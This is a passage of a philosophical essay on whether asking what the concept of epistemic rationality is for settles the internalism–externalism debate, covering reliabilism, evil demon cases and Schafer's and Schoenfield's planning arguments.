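# What epistemic rationality is for, and whether that decides between internalism and externalism

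## What the dispute is about and why anyone asks what the concept is for

Epistemic rationality is the standard people apply when they call a belief reasonable or unreasonable as an attempt to get at the truth. It differs from practical rationality. A patient may have an excellent practical reason to believe she will recover, because optimism helps patients recover, but her doctor can still ask whether the evidence supports her belief. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief epistemically rational. Internalists hold that it depends only on internal conditions, roughly on how things are from the believer's own point of view. Externalists hold that facts outside the believer's perspective, such as how reliable her eyesight or reasoning habits are, can also make a difference.

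An externalist can still think that the believer's perspective matters a good deal. She only has to accept that two people could be alike in every internal respect while one believes rationally and the other does not. Much of the literature uses the term "justified" belief instead of "rational" belief. Dogramaci (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, treats the two words as more or less equivalent in ordinary conversation, and many internalists do the same, but some externalists distinguish them.

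### Three meanings of "internal"

On the most traditional reading, a condition is internal if the believer can become aware of it by reflection alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who believes that Canada geese have landed in the park because a friend told her so. She can recall the friend's testimony, so it is internal, but she cannot discover by reflection how accurate the friend is about geese. On this reading, the friend's accuracy therefore has no bearing on whether her belief is rational. Philosophers call this view accessibilism, and its defenders include Roderick Chisholm and Laurence BonJour.

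Schoenfield (2015), in *Internalism without Luminosity*, defines internal conditions differently, as those that describe a person's current non-factive mental states. A mental state is factive if you can be in it only when some proposition is true. Seeing that it is raining is factive, but having an experience as of rain is not, because you could have that experience when it is not raining. The definition is a form of mentalism, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defend. It does not mention access, so it covers even an irritation that you could not detect by reflecting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* notes that leaving out access avoids a possible circularity. Having access to a fact seems very similar to knowing it, so a theory that explains justification by access, and then knowledge by justification, may end up explaining knowledge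 in terms of itself.

In *Epistemic Planning, Epistemic Internalism, and Luminosity*, Schafer (2017) calls a form of evaluation internalist if it gives the same verdict on any situations that the subject cannot tell apart from a first-person point of view. The conditions that determine the verdict need not be mental, and the subject need not always be in a position to know whether they hold. An argument for this modest internalism may therefore fail to establish the other two versions, and may also avoid objections to them. Many externalists suspect that internalists rely on luminous conditions, which are conditions you are in a position to know you are in whenever you are in them. Only accessibilism comes close to including that commitment in its definition.

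Internalists also usually limit their claim to the reasons a person has for a belief, leaving aside whether the belief is based on those reasons. A football coach may have excellent reasons to think his team will win and yet believe it out of wishful thinking. Whether his belief is based on his reasons depends partly on what caused it, and most philosophers now doubt that people can always find out the causes of their beliefs by reflection.

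### Reliabilism and two cases against it

The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, arrived at it by asking why earlier proposals had failed. According to one, a belief is justified if the believer is incapable of doubting it. But during Watergate, some people may have been so awed by the Presidency that they could not doubt Nixon's word even after the most damaging evidence came out, and that did not justify them in believing him. Goldman thought such beliefs are unjustified because of what causes them. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce errors, while perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly produce truths. He concluded that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, meaning the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs rather than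 false ones. This account also fits differences in degree, since a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards justifies a belief more than a glimpse from a great distance.

In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham states the simple version of the theory. In any possible world, a belief is justified (barring evidence against it) if and only if the psychological processes that caused or sustained it reliably produce true beliefs in that world. Goldman amends this for reasoning and memory, because even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. He requires only that these processes mostly produce true beliefs when they start from true ones. He says explicitly that a believer need not know that her belief is justified. For example, someone who has forgotten the compelling evidence she once had for a belief may still be justified in holding it, even though she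 can no longer say why.

BonJour challenged this theory in 1980 with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects who has no reason to think either that he has this power or that he lacks it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism counts the belief as justified. But it seems irrational to many people because, from Norman's perspective, it is no better than a hunch. Internalists conclude that a reliable process is not enough for rational belief.

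Some externalists doubt the verdict. Dogramaci grants that people hesitate over Norman, and cites work by Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues in which responses varied with cultural background. Others accept the verdict and strengthen the theory. Goldman later held that a belief is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led them not to hold it. An externalist can argue that Norman had such a process, since a moment's thought about where his conviction came from ought to have shaken it. The strengthened theory is still externalist because justification depends on which processes are in fact reliable.

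The demon victim case raises the opposite problem for reliabilism, that beliefs can seem justified even when they are unreliably formed. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, ask us to imagine that a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist has, unknown to us, made our perception, memory and inference unreliable. Simple reliabilism implies that our beliefs would then be unjustified. Lehrer and Cohen argue that we would be just as well justified as if these faculties were reliable, because our experiences and reasoning would be the same. On their account, justification is an evaluation of how well someone has pursued her epistemic goals, and improbable bad luck does not show that she pursued them badly. They credit Cohen with the criticism in a note to the paper, and he developed it a year later with a victim named Dupe.

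In Graham's version, Norma walks round a park while Vicki, her psychological duplicate, floats in a vat, where a computer gives her the same perceptual states. Internalists conclude that Vicki's beliefs are as justified as Norma's, so rational belief does not require a reliable process. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, whom Graham quotes, go further, holding that reliability has nothing to do with justification. The case does not support this stronger claim, because a process might have to be reliable in some circumstances to justify beliefs without having to be reliable in every circumstance where it justifies them.

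Several externalists build on that gap. They say the demon victim's beliefs are justified because her ways of forming them are reliable in the circumstances that matter, which might be the actual world or the conditions normal for human perception. Graham accepts a view of this kind but thinks it needs more defence than it usually gets. He gives the example of his Scottish banknotes, which would buy coffee in Glasgow but are not thereby worth anything in a New Jersey café. Defenders of the view similarly have to explain why reliability in one setting should make beliefs justified in another.

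Other externalists, including Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor, reject the internalist verdict. They say that justification is a good route to truth and that Vicki isn't on one. Graham calls this the "heroic" response, a label he takes from Ernest Sosa. Its defenders usually grant that Vicki is rational, and suggest that internalists have mistaken her rationality for justification. This may well save externalism about justification, but it doesn't help externalism about rationality, because it concedes to internalists that Vicki is rational.

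### Cohen's question and the standoff

The demon case also raises a problem for internalists. Rational belief surely has some connection to truth, and reliabilism gave a plain account of it. Lehrer and Cohen call this link "the truth connection", and Cohen asked what it could be if reliabilism is false. If whatever justifies a belief must guarantee its truth, then hardly any belief is justified, because people are always liable to error. If it must instead make the belief objectively likely to be true, then the demon victim is irrational after all.

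Lehrer and Cohen instead connect justification to truth through what the person accepts. They propose that a belief is justified only if, given everything else the person accepts, she is probably reliable about matters of that kind. The demon victim meets this condition, but someone who sees a table with no idea whether his eyesight is trustworthy does not. Lehrer and Cohen accept that he has information about the table but lacks justification and knowledge, though they do not expect everyone to agree. A further worry is that a person with wild enough background assumptions could meet the condition with beliefs that nobody would call rational. *Epistemic Value and the New Evil Demon* (2017) argues instead that justification is valuable for its own sake, whether or not it leads to truth. That would explain why we still care about justification in the demon's world, but it does less to explain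 how justification is related to truth.

Decades of further cases have not settled the matter. One of Goldman's early suggestions was to judge a process by its reliability in our world, even when the believer is in another. On this view, the demon victim's beliefs are justified. Goldman later described a counterexample, which he credited to Cohen, in which people in another world detect their surroundings through clairvoyance waves as accurately as we do by sight. Their beliefs seem justified, but the suggestion that fits the demon case implies that they aren't, because clairvoyance is not reliable in our world. Verdicts about such cases are not quite firm either. Lehrer and Cohen, who launched the demon objection, allow that there is some reason to say that the victim is less justified than she thinks, and they define a second kind of justification to account for this.

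Arguments from general principle have not settled the dispute either. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo objects that BonJour's arguments do not seriously challenge externalism, because they rely on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. Hannon, in a review of the collection *Epistemic Evaluation*, reports that the issue has seemed intractable for decades, and that many have come to think the disagreement is merely verbal, in William Alston's phrase "a vain beating of the air". The suspicion is understandable, because if one party responds to a case by saying "rational, yes, but not justified", and the other uses the two words for the same thing, another case of the same sort will not resolve their disagreement.

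### Asking what the concept is for

Gardiner (2015), in *Teleologies and the Methodology of Epistemology*, contrasts the method of cases with a newer method. Philosophers who use the method of cases test a theory against intuitions about a concept's extension, the set of things to which the concept correctly applies, so they presuppose that these intuitions are reliable. Those who use the newer method start from people's needs and ask what purpose the concept serves, or why a society that lacked it would feel the need to invent it. Edward Craig introduced this approach to epistemology in 1990, proposing that people use the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants.

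Dogramaci asks the same kind of question about rationality, namely what we would lose if words like "irrational" disappeared from the language. Without the word "water", life would be harder until we had a replacement, because people need to tell each other where there is water. It isn't obvious what we would lose without "irrational", and it seems odd that people who want true beliefs use the word to criticise someone as accurate as Norman.

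Such questions belong to metaepistemology, the study of what epistemic concepts and judgements are and do, as opposed to which beliefs are rational. Goldman explains the division by comparison with ethics. To define "right" in other ethical terms is a job for metaethics, whereas utilitarianism, which says that an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative, is a theory of which acts are right. Internalism and externalism are likewise theories about which beliefs are rational, or at least about what can make them so. A functional argument tries to reach a conclusion of that kind from a premise in metaepistemology:

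1. The concept of rational belief has purpose F.
2. Only a concept with feature G serves purpose F.
3. So the concept of rational belief has feature G.

An internalist might take G to be giving the same verdict on any situations the believer cannot tell apart, while an externalist might take it to be sensitivity to whether the believer's methods are in fact reliable. An opponent can dispute the first step by proposing a different purpose, or several. They can dispute the second by describing a concept that lacks G and serves F just as well. They can also dispute the move to the third by denying that a concept must have whatever features its purpose calls for.

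Klemens Kappel's proposal about knowledge, which Gardiner sets out, is an example of this pattern. Inquiry takes time and effort, and it has no natural stopping point because there are always more possible errors to rule out. People therefore need a way to mark that an inquiry has gone far enough, and Kappel suggests that the concept of knowledge meets this need. How far an inquiry needs to go seems to depend on how important it is to be right. Gardiner infers that the proposal favours the view that whether someone knows something depends partly on practical stakes. A critic could accept that the concept has this purpose but dispute the inference, because a single fixed standard, strict enough for most people's purposes, might meet the same need and be easier for a community to share.

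Internalists and externalists disagree most directly about the second step. Schoenfield challenges anyone who thinks that internalist norms are especially well suited to some role to explain why externalist norms could not play it equally well. She observes that an answer naturally has two parts: a well-motivated constraint on any norm that is to play the role, and a reason to think that only internalist norms satisfy that constraint. For example, an internalist who says that judgements of rationality serve to allocate blame still has to say what blame requires and why nothing external could meet the requirement.

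A different kind of theory also appeals to purpose and is easy to confuse with a functional argument. Graham holds that human perception has the function of reliably producing true beliefs in the same sense that the heart has the function of pumping blood, since hearts exist now because past hearts pumped blood. Vicki's perceptual system is working as it should, though in hopeless conditions, so on his account her beliefs keep a basic grade of justification. Simion (2025), in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, holds that the whole epistemic domain has the function of generating knowledge, and derives the norms for belief from that function. Both theories compete with simple reliabilism to explain what makes beliefs justified, and neither starts from what people use the concept of justification for. A rabbit's eyes have functions even though the rabbit has no concept of a rational belief. The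 purpose of the concept has to come from what people do with their judgements about rationality, one of which is deciding how to form their own beliefs.

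## Judging a belief rational as planning what to believe

Someone who learns how often eyewitnesses make mistakes may decide to give their reports less weight in future, which is a plan about how to form beliefs. Schafer thinks judgements of rationality serve much the same purpose as such plans. To call a belief rational is, in effect, to plan to hold it if you are ever in the believer's situation. He argues that a mild form of internalism follows, because nobody can sensibly plan to respond differently to situations she will be unable to tell apart.

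The idea that evaluations are plans comes from Allan Gibbard, an expressivist about normative judgement. Expressivists hold that someone who judges that a person ought to do something is at least partly in a state like a desire or an intention, and not just believing a fact about that person. Gibbard's plans are more flexible than everyday ones. According to *Epistemic Judgment and Motivation*, a paper on whether epistemic judgements move people to believe, you can make them for situations you know are hypothetical, and you can plan from another person's evidence instead of your own. Both features matter if judgements about other people are to count as plans. On this view, a juror who thinks a detective was right to suspect the butler is planning to suspect the butler in the hypothetical case where she is that detective and has that evidence. In 2003 Gibbard treated the judgement that someone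 knows something as a plan to rely on that person when forming one's own beliefs, and in 2012 he wrote explicitly of plans to believe.

### A creature that regulates its own beliefs

Schafer asks us to imagine designing a creature rather like us, with beliefs and desires that together guide its actions. We could hardwire some of its responses to evidence. But its experiences, needs and companions will vary, so we would want it to adjust other responses for itself, which would require something like policies for forming beliefs. Beliefs about which methods are reliable would help, but Schafer doubts they would be enough. A creature could be sure that eyewitnesses are right seven times in ten without having decided how to respond to their reports. We would also want such creatures to coordinate their methods, so they would need words to express these plans to one another. Once they had the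 words, they could think the corresponding thoughts.

Human beings are more complicated, but Schafer suggests that we call beliefs rational or irrational for largely the same purpose, to help us regulate our beliefs individually and together. He assumes only that we can characterise our epistemic concepts by their role in our lives, and that the creature's plans are a good model of that role. These assumptions don't commit him to expressivism, because someone who thinks that judgements of rationality are ordinary factual beliefs can accept both. "Poisonous", for example, describes a fact about mushrooms, even though people mainly use the word to decide what not to eat. Schafer can also use the model to ask which features of our present concept are essential to it. If planning what to believe requires us to treat indistinguishable situations alike, then the internalist part of the concept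 is essential. If not, that part may be what he calls "conceptual drift".

The planning model can allow that people cannot choose what to believe. Schafer agrees that a creature able to believe whatever it liked, regardless of the evidence, would hardly have beliefs at all, so he imagines one whose planning respects the nature of belief. He points out that people plan in this way when, for instance, they resolve to believe whatever the experts say on some subject. Schoenfield, who criticises his argument but accepts the planning model, gives another example. After reading the literature on disagreement, she might decide to suspend judgement about what is wrong with her car if a friend who is an amateur mechanic disagrees with her. She would then have affected what she will believe without believing anything at will.

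### Pollock's argument from guidance

John Pollock had already used the guidance of belief to argue for internalism, and he later restated the argument in a book with Joseph Cruz. *Epistemic Norms* (Pollock 1987) begins from the claim that epistemologists ask what to believe, so the norms they seek must be able to guide a person's own reasoning, even if other norms might serve for evaluating someone else's. These norms cannot work like a naval rulebook. If you had to look up the right norm before drawing any conclusion, you would first need a justified belief about which norm applied, then a further norm to reach that belief, and so on without end.

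The norms must also guide people while they reason, not just help them correct their reasoning afterwards. After a friend had driven off into what became a snowstorm, Pollock thought that she must have taken a coat, then realised that this was wishful thinking. He holds that people know better than to think like this even while they are doing it. If they could check their reasoning only afterwards, the check might itself be wishful thinking.

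Pollock compares reasoning to riding a bicycle. A learner hears that she should turn the handlebars to the right when the bicycle leans right, and with practice she does so without thinking. But her nervous system has no direct access to the bicycle's angle. It responds to sensations of balance or to her belief that the bicycle is leaning, so the norm she has actually learned must be about those sensations or beliefs. Similarly, Pollock argues, nobody can learn to draw conclusions only when a method is in fact reliable. At most she can learn to draw them when she believes the method is reliable, and that norm is internalist. He thinks this conclusively refutes externalist norms for belief.

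The comparison is less conclusive than that. The cyclist turns right when the bicycle leans right, and she uses her sensations of balance to do it. She can follow a norm by using an internal state without the norm being about that state. Alvin Plantinga objects in *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism* that the comparison also fails because norms for cycling require the rider to do certain things, while epistemic norms only permit her to believe things.

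An externalist could also accept that people must follow internalist norms but choose among those norms by how reliable they are. Pollock replies that this adds nothing. Under the norms you already have, discovering that you misjudge colours in dim light is a reason not to trust your eyes there, and you cannot act on the fact until you discover it. But he allows that externalist norms might be suitable for evaluating other people. This is a large concession, since Norman the clairvoyant and the demon victim are both other people. Schafer's version of the argument covers judgments about other people too, provided that judging another person's belief is like planning for her situation. It also depends less on how the nervous system works, because it is about what a person could sensibly plan to do.

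### Why indistinguishable situations get the same verdict

Schafer first published his argument in 2014. In outline it runs as follows:

1. To judge that a belief is rational in some situation has the role of planning to hold that belief when in that situation.
2. It is irrational to plan to respond in different ways to two situations if you are certain that your response will not depend on which of them you are in.
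3. When two situations are indistinguishable from a first-person point of view, your response will not depend on which of them you are in.
4. So rational judgements about what it is rational to believe treat such situations alike.

The second premise rests on what plans are for. Suppose a hotel guest plans to take the lift if its cable is sound and the stairs if it is frayed, but she knows she will have no way of finding out which it is. She will do the same thing either way. The plan's only point would be to make her choice depend on the state of the cable, and she knows it can't.

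Schafer applies this to a demon victim he calls Rene. If we judged that our perceptual beliefs were rational and his were not, we would in effect be planning to trust our senses when they are working and to distrust them when a demon is deceiving us. We know that we could not carry out the second part of that plan. This is compatible with the view, held by many externalists, that people in ordinary surroundings know that no demon is deceiving them. Even if you can know this when it is true, you would still believe the same things if a demon were deceiving you.

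The argument's conclusion is only that if a belief is rational in one situation, it is also rational in any situation the believer could not distinguish from it. This doesn't require people to be able to tell their true beliefs from their false ones, and it leaves open which beliefs are rational. For example, a sceptic could treat Rene's world and ours alike by planning to suspend judgement in both. Similarly, the argument implies that Norman is neither more nor less rational than an imaginary twin whose hunches feel the same but are worthless. To conclude that Norman is irrational, an internalist would need another premise, perhaps that anyone planning for unexplained hunches in general would plan to ignore them.

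### The milk in the fridge

The argument relies on a constraint about distinguishing situations, and Schoenfield asks how strong that constraint is meant to be. She represents a doxastic plan as a set of instructions of the form "in circumstances C, adopt belief state d". A plan is internalist if all the circumstances it mentions are internal, and externalist otherwise.

It is sensible to plan to go to the shop if there is no milk in the fridge and to stay at home if there is. A rule that let you plan different responses only to circumstances you can always tell apart would forbid this plan, because a milk hologram could make a fridge without milk look like it has some. An internalist might suggest planning instead to go to the shop if there appears to be no milk. This helps only if you can always tell how things appear to you, so the internalist is still relying on luminous conditions.

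A weaker constraint, that you must sometimes or usually be able to tell the circumstances apart, is much more plausible, but it permits externalist plans. People can usually tell whether there is milk in the fridge, and they can often tell whether they are seeing something or suffering from an illusion. Schoenfield concludes that planning does not require internalist plans, and she defends a different role for them. Schafer had tried to avoid the problem by pointing out that even the strong constraint permits a plan to water the garden if it doesn't rain, so long as the planner has no plan for what to do if it does. Schoenfield answers that people plan for both possibilities all the time. Schafer later conceded that his defence was insufficient as it stood.

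A case in Isaacs and Russell's *Updating Without Evidence* (2022) shows how much the strong constraint would forbid. Someone is about to look at a clock with a single pointer and no markings. The pointer is equally likely to be in any of twelve positions. When she looks, she will guess its position, and her guess is equally likely to be correct, one step too low or one step too high. A rule for forming beliefs is followable if planning to follow it guarantees that she will. When the pointer is at 2 or 4, she might guess 3 and do what the rule requires at 3. A followable rule must therefore require the same beliefs at 2, 3 and 4, and by the same reasoning at every position. Someone limited to followable rules could learn nothing by looking.

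She would do better to plan to divide her confidence equally between the pointer's actual position and its two neighbours. Two times in three, she will guess the position wrong and so misapply this rule. If the pointer is at 3 and she guesses 4, for example, she will divide her confidence between 3, 4 and 5 instead of between 2, 3 and 4. Yet Isaacs and Russell show that, of all the rules she might plan to follow, this one gives her the best expected accuracy. This is because a guess of 4 is equally likely to have come from a pointer at 3, 4 or 5, so once she has guessed 4, it is right to give each position a third of her confidence.

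The advantage is easy to calculate on a common measure of inaccuracy, which adds up the squared distance of each degree of confidence from the truth (1 for the actual position, 0 for the others):

| What she plans to do | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep equal confidence in all twelve positions | 11/12 |
| Be certain of the pointer's actual position | 4/3 |
| Divide her confidence between the actual position and its neighbours | 2/3 |

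Planning to be certain of the truth is worse than not looking, because she will be certain of something false two times in three. She will usually fail to follow the best plan exactly, but no reasonable constraint on planning should rule it out.

### What survives on the weak reading

Schafer accepts that his constraint needs restating. He begins with the version that even externalists should accept:

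According to Weak Distinguishability, you can rationally plan to do something in one circumstance but not in another only if you could, at least in principle, sometimes tell the two apart while in one of them.

He uses "distinguish" to mean only that what you do depends on which circumstance you are in. You need not have any belief about which it is, and the circumstances may be facts about the outside world. The constraint therefore permits the plan about the milk. But it forbids a plan that Schafer names "I Ain't 'Fraid of No Demons", on which you believe what your senses seem to show you in a normal environment but not in a demon's world. The plan is forbidden because what you do will never depend on which of these you are in.

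The constraint allows a more general plan, "Trust My Senses", on which you believe what your senses tell you except when they are deceiving you. People can often detect a deception, for instance when a stick looks bent in water. Schafer grants that Schoenfield is right about plans of this kind and that Weak Distinguishability alone does not establish internalism.

To get further, an internalist could try to show that anyone who adopts "Trust My Senses" is committed to the plan about demons. A demon's deception is one way for your senses to deceive you, so a plan for all deceptions seems to include a plan for that one. Schafer states the principle behind this thought:

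**Closure** is the principle that if it is rational to plan to do something under condition C, then for any further condition D it is also rational to plan to do it under C and D together.

Let C be that your senses are deceiving you, and D that a demon is making the deception undetectable. If "Trust My Senses" is rational, Closure implies that the plan about demons is rational too. Since the plan about demons isn't rational, neither is "Trust My Senses". The same reasoning would apply to any plan that distinguishes between circumstances you can usually but not always tell apart. Closure would thus turn the weak constraint into the strong one and again forbid the plan about the milk.

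But Closure seems false. It may be rational to plan to help you move house given that I have promised to, but not given that I have promised and you have released me. Schafer mentions such counterexamples and agrees that the reason for accepting the weak constraint is no reason to accept the strong one. If plans exist to make our actions more sensitive to our circumstances, a plan can do this without making our actions perfectly sensitive.

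Schafer points out that an externalist could adopt this whole discussion for her own side. Weak Distinguishability explains why it seems wrong to criticise Rene for trusting his senses, because criticising him would mean planning for the demon's world as though we could recognise it. The externalist can say that internalists were right about this but then generalised too far, tempted by something like Closure. On this reading, planning explains the intuitions behind internalism without supporting the theory. The externalist would still have to explain why people find Closure tempting if it is false, and what "Trust My Senses" implies about Rene, whose senses are deceiving him. If she says that the plan doesn't extend to cases like his, she has taken the first step towards Schafer's proposal.

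### Plans with "other things equal"

Schafer thinks everyday plans are less sweeping than they sound. In his example, Diane says she plans to water the garden if it doesn't rain. Todd asks whether she plans to water it even if it doesn't rain but she believes it has. She replies that of course she doesn't, because she was assuming everything else would be more or less normal.

Schafer then imagines a conversation in which Diane again denies that she plans to water the garden in the case Todd describes. Todd suggests that her real plan is to water it if it doesn't rain and things are otherwise normal, but this time she replies that she plans to water it if it doesn't rain, whatever else happens. Schafer finds this puzzling, because she has just said that she doesn't plan to water it in Todd's case. He concludes that plans like Diane's usually carry an unspoken clause, "other things being equal".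 He adds that the word "if" may have the same effect, since on Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals an "if" sentence concerns only the closest possible situations in which the condition holds, and these usually don't include strange cases.

These considerations suggest a more careful principle, which Schafer calls CP Closure, after *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal"). If it is rational to plan to do something under condition C, without restricting the plan to cases where other things are equal, then it is rational to plan to do it under C together with any further condition. The promise is not a counterexample, because a sensible plan to keep a promise is restricted to cases where nobody releases you from it. Combined with Weak Distinguishability, CP Closure implies that you may make an unrestricted plan to treat two circumstances differently only if you can always tell them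 apart. The plan about the milk is now acceptable if it doesn't also cover holograms, and "Trust My Senses" is acceptable if it doesn't cover demons.

Schafer thus arrives at two rules for planning what to believe:

- A plan may treat two scenarios differently only if you can always tell them apart, or if the plan is limited to cases that are otherwise normal.
- No plan, not even a limited one, may treat two scenarios differently if you can never tell them apart.

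This is a much weaker internalism than most of its defenders want. It lets you plan to believe something when you see it to be so, or even when you can thereby come to know it, and these are external conditions. Schafer is happy with this, since he treats knowledge separately. But it does not let you plan to believe one thing in ordinary surroundings and another in a demon's world. Schafer also doesn't need to assume that people have special access to their own minds. If there turned out to be no condition we can always detect, all our plans would need the unspoken clause, whether they concerned the weather or our own experiences.

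It is doubtful, though, that the two rules establish the internalist verdict that Rene's beliefs are as rational as ours. They require only that we not plan to respond differently in his situation, and we can comply by having no plan for it. If judging is planning, we would then be making no judgement about Rene. Schafer could secure the internalist verdict if our restricted plans are rough versions of an ideal masterplan, one that covers every possible case and needs no "other things equal". Such a plan would have to give Rene and us the same instructions. But Schafer accepts that if no condition is always detectable, there may be no rational masterplan. The remaining constraint would then rule out a difference between Rene and us without requiring us to call him rational.

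### Whether ordinary plans really leave out the strange cases

The argument now depends on CP Closure, which Schafer finds reasonably plausible, though he acknowledges that others may not. A referee for his paper suggested that Diane could quite naturally answer Todd differently, by saying that she does plan to water the garden even if it doesn't rain and she believes that it has. She won't water it in that case, but then she will have failed to carry out her plan. On this view, plans leave out many abnormal cases, such as a fire next door just as she picks up the hose, but still cover cases in which the planner is mistaken about whether the plan's condition holds. Internalists need plans to leave out those cases too.

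Schafer grants that Diane has failed at something, but replies that it is more natural to say she failed to form a correct belief about the weather. He doesn't think ordinary planners take any stand on what to do when they are ignorant in this way.

The referee's argument seems stronger. Suppose Diane puts out a rain gauge because she sometimes sleeps through showers and sometimes mistakes the neighbour's sprinkler for rain. She is guarding against believing that it has rained when it hasn't. It would be natural for her to say that she is making sure she sticks to her plan, and odd to say that her plan had nothing to do with such cases. Schafer could answer that Diane is protecting her plants, and that this goal covers more cases than her plan does. That is possible, but the example at least shows that planners are often concerned with their own mistakes.

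The clock is harder for him to explain. A correct guess of 4 and a mistaken guess of 4 are indistinguishable to the person looking, so CP Closure implies that her plan must leave out the cases in which she guesses wrongly. But she will guess wrongly two times in three, and a clause about otherwise normal conditions cannot sensibly exclude most of the occasions a plan is for. The cautious plan is also a good one because of those occasions. If she considered only her correct guesses, the best plan would be to feel certain of the pointer's position, which is in fact worse than not looking. Schafer might say that she can consider her mistakes when choosing a plan even though the plan doesn't cover them, but he could then no longer say, with Diane, that they are weird situations she isn't concerned with.

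A more general difficulty is that a plan may be worth having even though a separate plan for its hopeless cases would be pointless. It makes sense to plan to leave the building if there is a fire, but not to plan to leave if there is a fire that nobody can detect. This does not show that the original plan was irrational, or that it implicitly excluded undetectable fires. The planner wants to be out of the building in any fire, and she adopts the plan because it will get her out of most of them. If this is right, CP Closure is false, and the argument supports only Weak Distinguishability, which externalists can accept.

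### Whether judgements of rationality are enough like plans

The discussion so far has assumed the planning model. Plans move people to act, so if judgements of rationality function as plans, they should move people to believe. Sometimes they appear to. A scientist may wish her results had been different, still judge that they support a hypothesis, and come to believe it. More often, people just believe what they see or hear. *Epistemic Judgment and Motivation* allows that background judgements about what counts as good evidence may guide them even then, but questions whether these judgements guide people in the way plans do.

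*Epistemic Judgment and Motivation* distinguishes "strict" from "loose" motivation. Someone who plans to catch a train and walks to the station is strictly motivated, since we explain her walking by what she intended. If judgements of rationality motivated belief strictly, people would believe things because they intended to, which most philosophers think people can rarely or never do. Alternatively, these judgements could motivate belief loosely, by coming with a disposition to form the matching belief. Bob Beddor has proposed that a psychologically normal person who sincerely judges that she ought to believe something will typically be at least somewhat disposed to believe it. This is much easier to accept, but the paper objects that it restates the connection between judgement and belief without explaining it.

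Plans seem the natural model for an explanation, but they control what people do by controlling their intentions. If judgements of rationality work that way, the problem about intending to believe returns. If they work some other way, comparing them to plans is uninformative. The objection is aimed at expressivists such as Gibbard and Ridge, who say that epistemic judgements are plans or at least partly consist of them. It does less damage to Schafer, who needs only a similarity of function. Weak Distinguishability would hold for any state whose purpose is to make our beliefs depend on our circumstances, however it does so. CP Closure is more vulnerable to the objection, because the case for it rests on what sounds natural when people like Diane talk about their plans for action. The less our judgements about belief resemble such plans, the less we can learn about them from her conversation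 with Todd.

The beliefs it is best to plan for may also not always be the rational ones. In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) imagines that she is buying her son a pet and choosing between a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. She enjoys your being right and has an uncanny ability to match her choices to your beliefs. If you believe the pet is red, she will pick the red salamander. If you believe it is spotted, she will pick the spotted one, and if you remain neutral, she will toss a coin. Suppose you learn only that she is getting a salamander. It seems rational to be equally confident of red and spotted. But if you are planning now for that moment and want your beliefs to be accurate, you should plan to be certain that the pet is red, because she will then pick the red salamander and your belief will be true.

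Horowitz traces the problem to how people assess plans. Planners consider everything they expect to be true when they carry the plan out, including that they will have learned something and responded to it. When the time comes, they may not be aware of all this. A planner can therefore use information that the believer in the situation lacks, and internalists wanted to keep such information out of judgements of rationality. Horowitz prefers to say that a rational person is disposed to update on exactly what she has learned. We assess dispositions from the outside, as theorists, so a good disposition need not look good to the person planning ahead. Horowitz notes that this is awkward for internalists who think that rationality must be something we could endorse in advance.

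Few real cases resemble the salamander case, and Schafer could stipulate that judgements of rationality correspond to plans made without regard to the effects of holding the belief. But the reason for that stipulation would be that certainty about the red salamander seems irrational, not anything in the idea of planning.

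## What people who adopt a plan will actually do

Schafer looks for limits on the plans people can sensibly make. Schoenfield objects that ordinary planning leaves plenty of room for externalist plans, and starts instead from what people do after they adopt a plan. Someone who plans to trust only reliable informants will in practice trust the informants who seem reliable to her. Schoenfield thinks this gives internalist norms an important role in epistemology, even if people have no special access to their own minds.

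### The Externalist Challenge

Schoenfield argues against what she calls hardcore externalism, the view that internalist norms have no interesting role in epistemology. This view is stronger than externalism about rationality. Goldman, for example, has acknowledged that internalist norms may be well suited to deciding whom to blame. Schoenfield counts Timothy Williamson as a hardcore externalist, and thinks Srinivasan makes a strong case for the view in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege* (2015).

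Hardcore externalists can raise Schoenfield's Externalist Challenge, the demand that internalists explain why externalist norms could not serve equally well in the role internalists have chosen.

Suppose an internalist says that the role of epistemic rationality is to help us decide whom to blame. It seems wrong to blame a brain in a vat for her false beliefs, even though her perception is very unreliable. The natural explanation is that she has no way of knowing that it is unreliable. This suggests that we may blame people only for violating norms whose conditions are "luminous", meaning that people are always in a position to know about them. To get from this to internalism, the internalist must add that all and only internal conditions are luminous. Williamson has attacked the idea of luminous conditions with philosophical arguments, and Eric Schwitzgebel has attacked it with evidence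 that people introspect badly.

Saying that people can "usually" rather than "always" tell whether internal conditions hold would not help the internalist, because people can usually tell about external conditions too, such as whether there is milk in the fridge. She could say instead that people know their own minds in a special way, by reflection. Schoenfield replies that people also have a special faculty for recognising faces, and nobody thinks epistemology needs norms restricted to what that faculty can detect. The internalist would have to explain why reflection matters more. Schoenfield proposes looking at what internal conditions cause instead of asking how people know about them.

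### Paul Revere's lanterns

In her version of the Paul Revere story from the American Revolution, Revere and his friends need to tell others which way the British are coming. Revere proposes to light one lantern if they come by land and two if they come by sea, and everyone agrees. Then someone points out that the British might use decoys to make it look as if they were taking the other route. The group starts to doubt the plan, but John Hancock cannot see why. He says the plan is to light one lantern if the British really are coming by land, not if they only appear to be.

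Hancock is right about what Revere must do to follow the plan. But Revere will rely on his eyes, so if he makes this plan, he will light one lantern when the British appear to be coming by land and two when they appear to be coming by sea. His friends want accurate news to get out, so they should judge the plan by what he will do as a result of making it.

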